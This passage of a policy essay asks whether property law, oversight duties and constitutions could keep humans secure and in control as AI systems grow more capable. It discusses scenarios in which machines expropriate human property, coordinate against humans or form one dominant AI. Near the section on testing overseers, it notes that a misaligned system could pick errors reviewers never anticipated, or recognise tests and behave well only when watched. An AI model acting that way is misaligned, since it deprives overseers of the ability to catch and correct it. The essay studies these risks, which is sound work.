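The economist Robin Hanson thought law could provide this protection. In *Prefer law to values* (2009), he describes asking his students what sort of future robots they would want. Most wanted weak, short-lived ones that would stay below humans in status. Experts at a workshop accepted powerful robots but insisted that they have the right values.

Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point. Someone who had to emigrate would want a country that had a use for her skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. She would not look for one full of stupid and sickly people, or choose one from a survey of its inhabitants' values. If she were retiring, she might care less about using her skills but would still want her property to be safe. Hanson argued that people facing vastly more capable machines would be like the retiree. Their "retirement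 income" would come from what they owned, and in so rich a world it should buy them a comfortable place, though not a central one.

Hanson himself says this hope depends on machines keeping the peace with people under the same law that they use among themselves. In *Chalmers Reply #2* he thought it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties than to prove that machines and all their successors would keep benign values. A reader replied that property is itself only a social convention. Any defence of Hanson therefore has to explain why machines would keep that convention.

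The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that machines might respect human property out of self-interest. At first people will own the computers, factories and power supplies, so AI-run firms could grow faster by leasing these than by building their own. Firms that refused to deal with people would lose to firms that traded with them. Patel compares the later relationship to the one between American workers and pensioners. Few workers would voluntarily give part of their pay to a retired stranger, but they pay their taxes because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. They might leave if the tax rate were 99% or if the law forbade them to work. Patel therefore wants people to honour their contracts with machines and give the machines a stake in the existing order.

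Patel's argument is strongest for the early years, when machines still need to lease factories and power stations. Once they own these, machines that leave the legal system and run their own economy are not much worse off than machines that stay in it and pay taxes.

### Fear of being next

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that machines would respect human property even if people lived entirely off what they owned and did no useful work. He expects that property to be safe because taking it would make every machine less sure of keeping its own. His argument therefore doesn't depend on machines wanting to buy human labour, as Salib and Goldstein's does. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

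He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, which he values at about $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war. Affection for Alaskans explains part of their restraint, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that every other American would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. (The prize would also be small, at about $3,000 for each of the other Americans.)

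His evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of seizing factories and grain between 1918 and 1921. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war was going on at the same time, so the seizures can't account for the whole collapse. More importantly, the peasants and factory owners stopped producing, which rentiers who do no work could not do.

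Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, objected that machines could distinguish between those who do something useful and those who don't, and take only from the second group. Assadi answered that this line would move as machines became obsolete. If weak, medium and strong machines are all at work, the weak ones will be obsolete one day, and by then they will own property. They would therefore not want to establish a rule that lets the strong rob the obsolete. The strongest machines might feel safe, but they would have to consider that the weaker ones might strike or demand higher pay.

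A simple calculation shows how large the risk of losing wealth to other machines must be to deter machines from seizing human property. Let h be the share of all wealth that people own, with machines owning the rest, and suppose that the machines would divide the human share in proportion to what each already has. Seizing it would raise the machines' total wealth from 1 − h to 1, but each machine would then face an added risk, r, of losing everything to other machines. Ignoring the costs of fighting and any fall in output, seizure would increase a machine's expected wealth only if 1 − r is greater than 1 − h, or equivalently, if r is smaller than h.

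If people own half of everything, the fear of losing its own property next is enough to restrain a machine only if it puts the chance of that above 50%, but if people own 1%, a chance just above 1% is enough. On this argument, people would be safest once they were relatively poor, and in most danger while they still owned most of the world and machines had just become able to take it. At that stage, however, the machines might still need human factories and workers.

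Assadi thinks giving machines property rights would also give companies a commercial reason to make them share human goals. If machines could demand wages, a company would recover its training costs only from a machine that wanted to pay them back. Filan replied that a company able to instil that wish could presumably instil any other, and so would not need property rights for safety. Assadi answered that values may drift over many generations of machines, and that people will want the law to protect them when that happens.

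### Property for machines only

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares reject the idea that robbing people would make machines afraid of one another. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from his hen thinks he is a thief. Machines could likewise respect each other's property and ignore that of humans, and every machine would gain. In the calculation above, r would then be close to zero.

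They also expect machines to have better evidence of one another's honesty than past behaviour. One machine might inspect another's mind to check whether it intended to steal. If that proved too hard, machines could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build a third machine that both trusted to represent them. People couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. There might also be only one dominant AI, or several might merge, and then no other AI would be left to follow the bad example of stealing from people.

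Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI becomes dominant. He puts the chance of a rapid explosion in software ability at 5–10%, partly because the supply of chips could not grow much during one. He also expects machines to work alongside people for a long time because their skills are uneven. As an example, he noted that leading models beat nearly all programmers in competitions but could not fully replace junior developers. That example is already dated, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

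Assadi is more doubtful that machines could verify one another. Neural networks can't see how even they themselves work, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. He also denies that a gap in sophistication leads to theft. A man selling ice cream on a beach may understand nothing about Amazon's corporate structure, but Amazon doesn't take his cart. People don't trade with ants, although ants could clean the insides of pipes, because nobody can explain an offer to an ant, whereas machines will be able to talk to people.

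The same courts protect Amazon and the ice cream seller, though, and stealing the cart would cost Amazon far more than the cart is worth. The comparison shows that unequal parties can live under one law, but Assadi needs to show that the stronger party would keep such a law if it ran the courts.

Filan suggested a harder test: if fear of being next protected the weak, people who expect superhuman machines ought to stop killing pigs, to set a better example. Assadi replied that pigs do not respect anyone's life either, and that until recently hardly anybody had thought about future machines. Filan's impression is that vegetarianism is more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but that most of them still eat meat. If so, fear of being next has not persuaded most of these people, even though they take the danger seriously.

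Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws put ordinary mice in charge. The mice make decisions by running across a board with the options written on it. They own most of the property, and the human residents must use it for the mice's benefit. Nobody could say when or how this arrangement would end, but Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would soon hold nearly all the power, because a legal order so far removed from people's actual abilities is unstable.

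### Owners who could not defend themselves

The law doesn't require owners to understand or defend what they own. A three-year-old can inherit a company, and a woman with severe dementia can keep her house. Trustees and guardians manage such property, and courts supervise them. But the trustees and judges were once children themselves and expect to grow old, and many of them love somebody who is helpless. If machines filled all these posts, people would need another reason to expect the same care.

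Pensioners are a better comparison than infants, because many of them live on savings and few could defend those savings by force. Assadi's logic fits them well, since a worker who robbed the old would set a precedent for being robbed in his own old age. But pensioners also vote and have children who would object, and Assadi prefers not to rely on this case because people have special norms about the elderly. Every worker also ages, whereas machines might expect engineers to keep upgrading them and so have less reason to worry about becoming obsolete.

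Rentiers who form a separate group have done worse. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed about 800 religious houses in England and Wales and took their lands. The houses lived largely on rents and had no soldiers, and a large rebellion in the north failed to save them. The Crown later took the endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead, so expropriation spread, but only to similar targets. Other landowners kept their property, and many of them bought monastic land from the king. If machines could distinguish human property from their own as easily as Tudor landowners could distinguish monastic land from theirs, they might also see its seizure as a chance to gain, rather than as the threat Assadi expects them to see.

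The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi, who discusses them at length. Under a policy associated with Thomas Jefferson, they had taken up modern farming and a government modelled on that of the United States. They had treaties, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. American troops drove them out in 1838 anyway, and thousands died.

Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes learned not to trust the United States and the wars that followed cost more. He may be right, but the United States still made the mistake, and it did little to make white Americans doubt their titles to their own land. He also holds that machines are more likely to respect human property if both sides start out in one legal system, but the Cherokee had gone a long way towards joining the American one.

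His claim that conquerors seldom take everything is better supported. The Spanish made nobles of the Aztec royal family, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. But conquerors found it easier to govern through these rulers, and people who only collected income from their property would have no such use. In Tasmania, British colonists had little use for the Aboriginal inhabitants. They killed many of them in the decades after 1800 and moved most of the survivors to a small island. Assadi considers this the most plausible case in which taking everything served the takers' interests. He attributes it to the enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system.

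Partial expropriation might leave people well off. If machines took nine-tenths of human property after the economy had grown a hundredfold, people would still own ten times as much as they do now. But the machines might not stop there. Yudkowsky warns that great wealth does not make anyone generous. He calculates that a superintelligence that captured all the Sun's output would give up less than a billionth of it by sparing the sunlight that falls on Earth. That is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of $170 billion, which he wouldn't hand over without a reason. Machines would have a reason to leave people some property if they feared being expropriated next, or if they cared about people. Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if machines get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

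### Losing property lawfully

Machines could legally take what people own if the laws changed. Hanson noted that natives who admit many immigrants to a democracy might worry that the newcomers would vote to overturn the laws under which the natives prosper. Even without votes, machines might get laws changed if they could persuade legislators or pay for their campaigns.

A land tax can force people to sell their homes even if the law treats human and machine owners alike. Suppose a family owns a house on land worth $100,000 and pays 1% of the land's value in tax each year, or $1,000. If machines seeking a site for a data centre bid up land in the area until the plot is worth $10 million, the tax rises to $100,000 a year. The family is now rich on paper but must sell, and farmland and building plots elsewhere have become more expensive too. The tax harms people more because they need land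 for food and housing, while machines can put the same land to more profitable use.

Dilution shrinks a shareholder's stake when a company issues new shares to other people. If a person owns 1% of a company that increases its shares by 5% a year and sells her none of them, she will own less than 0.09% after fifty years. This harms her if the managers sell the shares cheaply to their friends or themselves, but not if the buyers pay full value, because the company then has more money. Company law forbids much of this self-dealing, but she would have to notice it and prove it against managers far more capable than her lawyers. Majority owners can also vote to buy out a minority. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, a parent company with 90% of the shares can usually do so without a vote. The minority shareholders get money and can ask a court to decide whether it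 is enough, but they then have to find something else to invest in.

Even if property rights were perfectly secure, people's share of total wealth would shrink if they spent a larger part of their income than machines did. Suppose both earn 10% a year on their wealth, and machines reinvest all of it while people spend half. After fifty years, human wealth has grown more than elevenfold, but the ratio of human to machine wealth has fallen to about a tenth of what it was. This relative decline is harmless if people want things that machines make cheaply. But if the price of land rises as fast as the machines' wealth, people can afford only about a tenth as much land as before.

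Property rights also do little for people who own nothing. The poorest half of the world's adults hold about 2% of its wealth, and many of them would have no retirement income in Hanson's sense. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Both require a state that can collect money from the owners of machines, or from the machines themselves if they own property. A constitutional limit on taxes could protect human owners from ruinous taxation, but if it also limited taxes on machines, it would leave less money for everybody else.

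## Do human oversight duties keep people in charge of automated decisions?

Someone whose property is secure can still lose a loan, a job or a benefit because of an automated decision. Several laws therefore require a human to be involved in such decisions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who takes an active part in a system's operation, from one "on the loop", who supervises and intervenes only when necessary. If the system runs without either, humans are "out of the loop".

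Legislators wrote these rules mainly to protect individuals from unfair treatment. The rules also test in practice whether law can keep people in effective control of machines, because software already makes decisions faster than its supervisors can read them.

### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to face certain decisions made by machines alone. Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging human conduct on the basis of automated personality profiles. A European directive of 1995 told member states to create a broader right. Neither the French law nor the directive seems to have had much practical effect.

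Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on her. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. Even then, she must be able to get a human to intervene, give her side and contest the result. If a firm breaks these rules, she can complain to a data protection authority, challenge the authority's ruling in court and sue the firm for compensation. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

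The weak point of Article 22 of the GDPR is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under official guidance, a decision falls outside the article if a person reviews it meaningfully and considers other factors. Huq notes that the GDPR doesn't explain how to judge the quality of that review. A bank could therefore hire a clerk to approve the computer's refusals and argue that Article 22 no longer applied.

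The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions. If that was right, nobody had to explain the refusal to her, because SCHUFA hadn't made the decision and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

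The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and the Court left a German court to decide whether German law contained a valid one. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so firms have to obey it even if nobody complains.

The ruling depends on the German court's factual finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It is less clear what would happen if a bank refused 70% of low scorers. A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that bank employees have stopped thinking, since careful employees would agree with an excellent system nearly all the time. To tell careful employees from unthinking ones, a court would need to know what they do when the system is wrong.

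### A duty to build a stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act places duties on companies but gives the person affected no right to demand a human decision. It covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the firms that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

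When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule if they consider the double check disproportionate in policing, border control, migration or asylum, where a false match may do the most harm.

A person harmed by a bad decision can complain to a regulator and, in many cases, ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role in the decision. *Art. 14 Human Oversight*, a compliance guide from myctrl.tools, puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 14 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

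These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

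Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Statutes rarely name a psychological problem like this. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the problem between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The division matters because a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases its employees must finish each day.

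### A treaty awaiting ratification

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states to ensure "adequate" oversight suited to the context and risks, but doesn't specify what a human overseer must be able to do (Council of Europe, 2024). Where an AI system significantly affects human rights, the people affected must have effective procedural safeguards. States must also let them complain to a competent authority and give them enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially shaped. This last provision is broader than Article 22 in one respect, because it still applies when a human signs off on the decision.

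The treaty excludes national defence and doesn't require states to apply it to activities that protect national security. Each state may choose how to deal with private companies. The EU has declared it will do so through the AI Act, so much of the treaty's effect on companies in Europe won't begin until the duties the EU has just postponed come into force.

By June 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe (2026). It will enter into force about three months after it has five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists only one ratification, made in May 2026 by the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member state.

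In late 2026, then, Article 22 is the only one of the three that a person in Europe can use against an automated decision.

### Why insist on a human?

Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that makes a good case for human decisions. Catherine Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly failed her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. Nothing prompts a program that has confused two people to check its result, but an official can see that the woman in front of her doesn't match the file.

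Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the common argument that machines should take over because people make bad decisions. They argue that judging people involves special emotional and moral considerations, which comparisons of error rates omit. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. This is closer to what republican theorists want than a right to have an official look at the file, because it makes the decision-maker answer to the person under its power.

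Huq accepts that these worries are serious but denies that they justify a general right to a human decision. He considers only decisions by governments, and first disputes the belief that humans are more accurate. For tasks that either could do, such as predicting who will miss a court date, he finds that machines often produce fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. It went back to relying on human judgement and found far fewer of them.

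He also doubts that human officials treat people as individuals while machines treat them as statistics, since officials often rely on generalisations too. And he doesn't think individual rights would do much about the power that machine learning gives to governments and large firms. He thinks fifty years of procedural rights for American criminal defendants suggest that a powerful state finds other ways to get what it wants.

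Huq suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one from a system that uses sound data, performs well and respects privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his view as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

Huq's argument is strong if the aim is to treat individuals well. Taylor needed a correct background check more than a human one. But people still need to be in charge, because somebody has to decide what counts as well calibrated and check whether a system meets that standard. Some of the limits Huq placed on his argument are also out of date. He thought machines would be unsuited to decisions with an ethical element for the foreseeable future, but he was writing about tools that predict a number, and AI systems now also write the reasons for official rulings.

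Shany (2023) finds that advocates who won recognition for new human rights usually justified them with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. The right to a human decision has plenty of political support, but the analysis behind it is weaker because it assumes that human involvement improves decisions.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He compared what the policies expect of overseers with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies may do harm. They make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm because people assume the overseer will catch its mistakes,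 and they let the agency and the vendor blame the overseer when she doesn't.

A human and a machine working together can have the weaknesses of both, along with new ones such as confusion over who is watching for what. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the mistake of expecting the pair to have the strengths of both. The initials come from old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", and a legislator who reads such a list might make this mistake.

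Legislators also seldom say what purpose the human should serve, as shown by Crootof and colleagues. They distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons, treating people with dignity, slowing the process down, taking the blame and just preserving a job. These roles call for different people and working conditions. For example, a person needs time and expertise to correct errors but not to take the blame.

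Several experiments published in 2025 provide evidence that people trust machine-learning systems too much. Huq had seen no strong evidence of this in 2020. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Those advised by a system that discriminated were just as likely to follow it as those advised by one designed to be fair, and human oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

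Wilson and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI*, in which 528 people chose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI advice, they picked white and non-white candidates at about the same rate, but when the recommendations were severely biased towards one group, they followed them in up to 90% of cases.

Training may not be enough to solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

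In a larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI's work on a data-labelling task. Some had to correct any error they flagged, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who liked it.

These experiments were short, and the participants knew that no real patient or applicant would suffer. Professionals might take more care at work. But errors were common in the experiments, and people tend to miss errors more often when they are rare. An overseer who has approved several hundred correct decisions in a row has learned to expect the next one to be correct too.

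In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers the main purposes proposed for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has failed at all of them. He wants the law to protect human agency by other means, either alongside humans in the loop or instead of them.

### Ten thousand decisions a day

Suppose an agency's system makes 10,000 decisions a day and the law requires a person to review each one. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 833 hours a day. The agency would need about 104 full-time reviewers working eight hours a day without breaks.

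If the system gets 2% of its decisions wrong, it makes 200 errors a day. If reviewers catch half of them, 100 remain. At five minutes per decision, each reviewer sees 96 a day. About two of those are wrong, and she catches one. The agency is paying for slightly more than a full day's work per corrected error, so its managers will probably ask whether reviewers need the full five minutes.

The next table shows the effect of cutting review time. The shares of errors caught are invented, but they reflect the fact that a reviewer with no time to read the file can only check whether the recommendation looks normal.

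| Time per decision | Reviewers needed | Decisions per reviewer per day | Share of errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 104 | 96 | 50% | 100 |
| 2 minutes | 42 | 240 | 25% | 150 |
| 30 seconds | 10 | 960 | 5% | 190 |

At 30 seconds per decision, the agency saves nine-tenths of the reviewers' wages, but the reviewers are in effect just approving decisions. The paperwork is the same in all three cases, with a human signature on each of the 10,000 decisions. The agency's formal control is also the same, because reviewers may still reject any decision. Article 14 sets no minimum time for review.

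Nevada planned to use AI to draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits, with a human referee checking and signing each one. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) quotes the aim of cutting the process "from three hours to five minutes". At that pace, a referee who used to complete two or three rulings a day could sign 96. She may revise a draft if she disagrees, but the state will then investigate the discrepancy, which gives her a reason to agree. Under the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment, a European court might well treat the draft as the real decision. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Hindi's *Green* (2025), a University of Michigan notice.

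So far the example has assumed that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they overturn 1% of the 9,800 correct ones, they add 98 errors to the 100 they missed. The total is then 198 errors a day, two fewer than without the work of the 104 people.

This problem gets worse as machines improve. If the system's error rate falls to 0.2%, it makes only 20 errors a day, and reviewers who catch half of them prevent 10. They do more harm than good if they wrongly overturn more than about one correct decision in a thousand. If a system is much better than its reviewers, a rule that lets them change its decisions could make the average decision worse, as Huq would expect. But people who can't tell when the system is wrong also can't tell when it has started to pursue something its owners don't want.

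### Better uses for reviewers

The agency could thoroughly review 500 randomly chosen decisions each day instead of glancing at all of them. At half an hour per decision, it would need about 31 reviewers. At an error rate of 2%, the sample would contain about ten errors. If the rate doubled, it would contain about 20. A count that high would rarely occur by chance at the old rate, so careful auditors would notice the change within a day or two. They could then have engineers repair the system and reopen earlier cases. Until they did, the other 9,500 people each day would get no review.

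Appeals could help some applicants. Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023) propose in *How AI can Learn from the Law* that human experts step in only on appeal. Applicants often know things about their lives that are not in the file. Suppose that half of the 200 errors harm the applicant, that half of those applicants appeal, and that another 150 people appeal without good grounds. With 25 reviewers, the agency could spend a full hour on each of the 200 appeals. But 50 people with a good case would never appeal, perhaps because they were ill, busy or unaware that a machine had made a mistake, and nobody would appeal against an error in their own favour.

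One way to relieve time pressure on reviewers is to slow decisions down. A law could cap the number of cases a reviewer may sign in a day, or require her to record her own view before she sees the machine's. Huq, who rejects the general right, accepts that human involvement can be a useful brake on some uses of state power, such as lethal drones. But delay can hurt the people waiting for a decision. An applicant who can't pay her rent may prefer a decision today with a 2% chance of error to a more accurate one in six weeks.

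Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the human and the machine as one system, and cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have done so with some success. Railway regulators require a driver in the cab, but they also set rules for training, rest and the design of the controls. For automated decisions, the equivalent would be rules on reviewers' workload and expertise, and protection for reviewers who disagree with the machine.

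The most useful addition would be to test the overseers. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of harmless bags to see whether screeners notice. If the agency added four decisions it knew to be wrong to each reviewer's daily pile, it would run 416 tests a day across its 104 reviewers, enough to estimate the share of errors they catch to within about five percentage points. The planted errors would also keep reviewers alert, because about six in every hundred decisions would be wrong instead of two. They would also give courts a way to tell meaningful review from rubber-stamping, which neither Article 22 nor the SCHUFA judgment provides.

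The tests can cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of. A misaligned system trying to get an error past its reviewers would choose one that nobody had anticipated. A capable system might also recognise the tests, and could then behave well only when it was likely to be caught.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get approval through a democratic process before adopting the system. An agency that couldn't produce the evidence would have to do without the system. The Council of Europe's treaty goes some way towards this by requiring states to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. Huq would also rule out machines where there is nothing suitable to predict, as when a school district has no good measure of what makes a teacher effective.

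A test for such bans should cover the stop button as well as the review of single decisions. If the agency halts its system, people have to make the 10,000 daily decisions. At an hour each, that takes 1,250 trained officials, and the agency employs 104 reviewers. Its managers may lawfully press the button at any time, but after a few days without benefit payments, they would face enormous pressure to switch the system back on. To keep effective control, the agency would need a reserve of trained people or a simpler backup system, and would have to keep paying for it even in years when nothing went wrong.

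## Can constitutions stop public power from passing to machines?

A legislature could repeal a law requiring a reserve of human officials if it no longer wanted to pay for them. A constitutional limit would be harder to remove. But the people who wrote today's constitutions rarely thought to reserve public power for humans, because only humans could exercise it at the time. The protection that exists comes mostly from older rules they wrote for other purposes.

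### Offices, oaths and signatures

The American president must be a natural-born citizen and at least 35 years old, and members of Congress must also be citizens above a minimum age. These rules would keep a machine out unless a court accepted it as a citizen. The Constitution sets no such qualifications for federal judges, who don't even have to be lawyers, but it does require them to take an oath to support it. Wright wonders whether a robot could genuinely take an oath of office or would only be rewiring itself to carry out certain tasks. Anyone who thought it could take one would already have accepted that the robot has much of what personhood is usually thought to require.

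Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to judges. It also requires that, as a rule, public servants with a duty of loyalty to the state exercise its authority. This allows exceptions, but a government that replaced most of its officials with software would have trouble calling that an exception.

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed something close to a machine minister when he put a chatbot called Diella in his cabinet and gave it responsibility for public procurement. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running Diella, so the power legally stayed with him.

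Rules about public office determine who signs a decision, but power can move to machines without changing who signs. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists early cases. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre used AI to draft legislation in 2023, the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do so nationally, and some American federal judges have used AI to research and draft opinions. Porto Alegre's city council passed its ordinance, which concerned water meters, without knowing that ChatGPT had written it.

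Limits on delegation address this problem more directly. Congress may let an agency make rules only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for lacking one since 1935. The Court has been stricter about handing power to private parties. In 1936 it rejected a law that let coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors.

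Private parties may still advise the government, and their advice can be very influential. For example, a private company calculates the figures that determine how much American telephone companies must pay into a subsidy fund, and its projections take effect if the Federal Communications Commission does nothing for fourteen days. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2025 because the company is subordinate to the Commission, which makes the final decision. By the same reasoning, an agency could probably let a machine write its rules as long as officials could reject them. But officials who have time to check a few projections in fourteen days would not have time to check ten thousand pages of rules.

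Due process requires a government to give people notice and a fair hearing before it takes their liberty or property. In 2017 a federal judge let Houston teachers challenge their school district's use of a secret algorithm to rate their work, because they had no way to check its scores for mistakes, and the district later settled. Due process works well against a machine that produces an unexplained number, but it is a weaker barrier to current AI systems, which can write pages of plausible reasons for almost any decision.

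### Where constitutional rights stop

Most constitutional rights protect people only from governments. If police use face recognition to find and arrest peaceful protesters, the protesters can sue under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. They cannot use it to sue a company whose AI assistant refuses to discuss their cause with a hundred million users. The Supreme Court ruled in 1883 that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantees restrain states, not private businesses.

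Some constitutional limits also bind private parties. The US ban on slavery binds everybody, and in 1946 the US Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to a company that owned a whole town in Alabama. South Africa's constitution goes further and binds companies wherever the nature of a right makes that suitable.

People usually defend the distinction by saying that a company can't imprison anyone and its customers can go elsewhere. Both arguments are weaker if a few companies supply the AI that everybody depends on, including the government. Kolt expects a handful of underlying models to power most of the agents that draft, interpret and enforce law. An agent that drafts statutes and another that decides cases might run on the same model and share its biases, which he calls a "legal monoculture".

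If officials in different branches of government relied on similar AI models, this would undermine Madison's plan to have rival officials check one another. A court is meant to catch the legislature's mistakes, but a judge whose AI assistant reasons like the legislature's is likely to miss them too. A constitution could require the branches to use models from different developers. That would help a little, although developers train their models on much of the same text.

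It would also leave the developers' influence in place. They decide which principles to train into a model, and citizens have no constitutional right to vote on those principles or to see them.

### Laws that people can't follow

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller explained what law requires through the story of King Rex, who tries to reform his country's laws and fails in eight ways. Among other things, Rex keeps his rules secret, writes them so that nobody can understand them, demands the impossible and changes the rules so often that nobody can plan. Fuller concluded in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a ruler who fails badly enough in any one of these eight ways has not made law at all.

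Kolt argues that machines could repeat several of Rex's failures because of their abilities. Suppose a tax authority's system rewrites its rules every night to close the loopholes people found that day. A shopkeeper who learned the rules on Monday may break them on Tuesday, so the rules fail the test of stability. If the system justifies them with reasoning that no human can follow, they also fail the test of intelligibility. And if it requires her to guard against every risk that it could have foreseen, she can't comply. Kolt adds that rules that adapt in real time would lack the generality and publicity that law needs, and would amount to arbitrary power.

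Human lawmakers already do badly on these tests. American federal regulations fill well over 100,000 pages, and nobody has read them all. Machines might help by removing contradictions, and the shopkeeper could have software that checked the rules each morning and listed what she had to do. She could then comply, but neither she nor her neighbours could judge for themselves whether a rule was fair or whether the authority had followed it. People can resist a government together only if they can all see that it has broken a rule, and they can't see that if only machines can read the law.

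Machines would do very well on another of Fuller's tests, that officials enforce the rules as published. Human police can't detect most offences, but machines that watched every camera and account might detect nearly all of them. Kolt warns that such perfect enforcement could end civil disobedience and block reform, because people who wanted to challenge a law might face punishment before they could make their case.

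Enforcing a law can make it possible to overturn it, as happened with Connecticut's ban on contraceptives. The state almost never prosecuted anyone for using them, and in 1961 the US Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge partly for that reason. Estelle Griswold then opened a birth control clinic in New Haven, was promptly arrested, and won her case in 1965. But perfect enforcement would have prevented the long period before her case in which thousands of couples broke the law and their neighbours saw that no harm came of it. Public opinion on homosexuality and cannabis also changed while many people were breaking the law without being punished.

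Whoever controlled the enforcing machines would gain a great deal of power. Kolt mentions companies that might tell their agents to overlook certain laws for commercial reasons, and authoritarian governments that might use agents against dissenters. A police chief who wants to do either today needs officers who will go along.

### Machines that write their own rules

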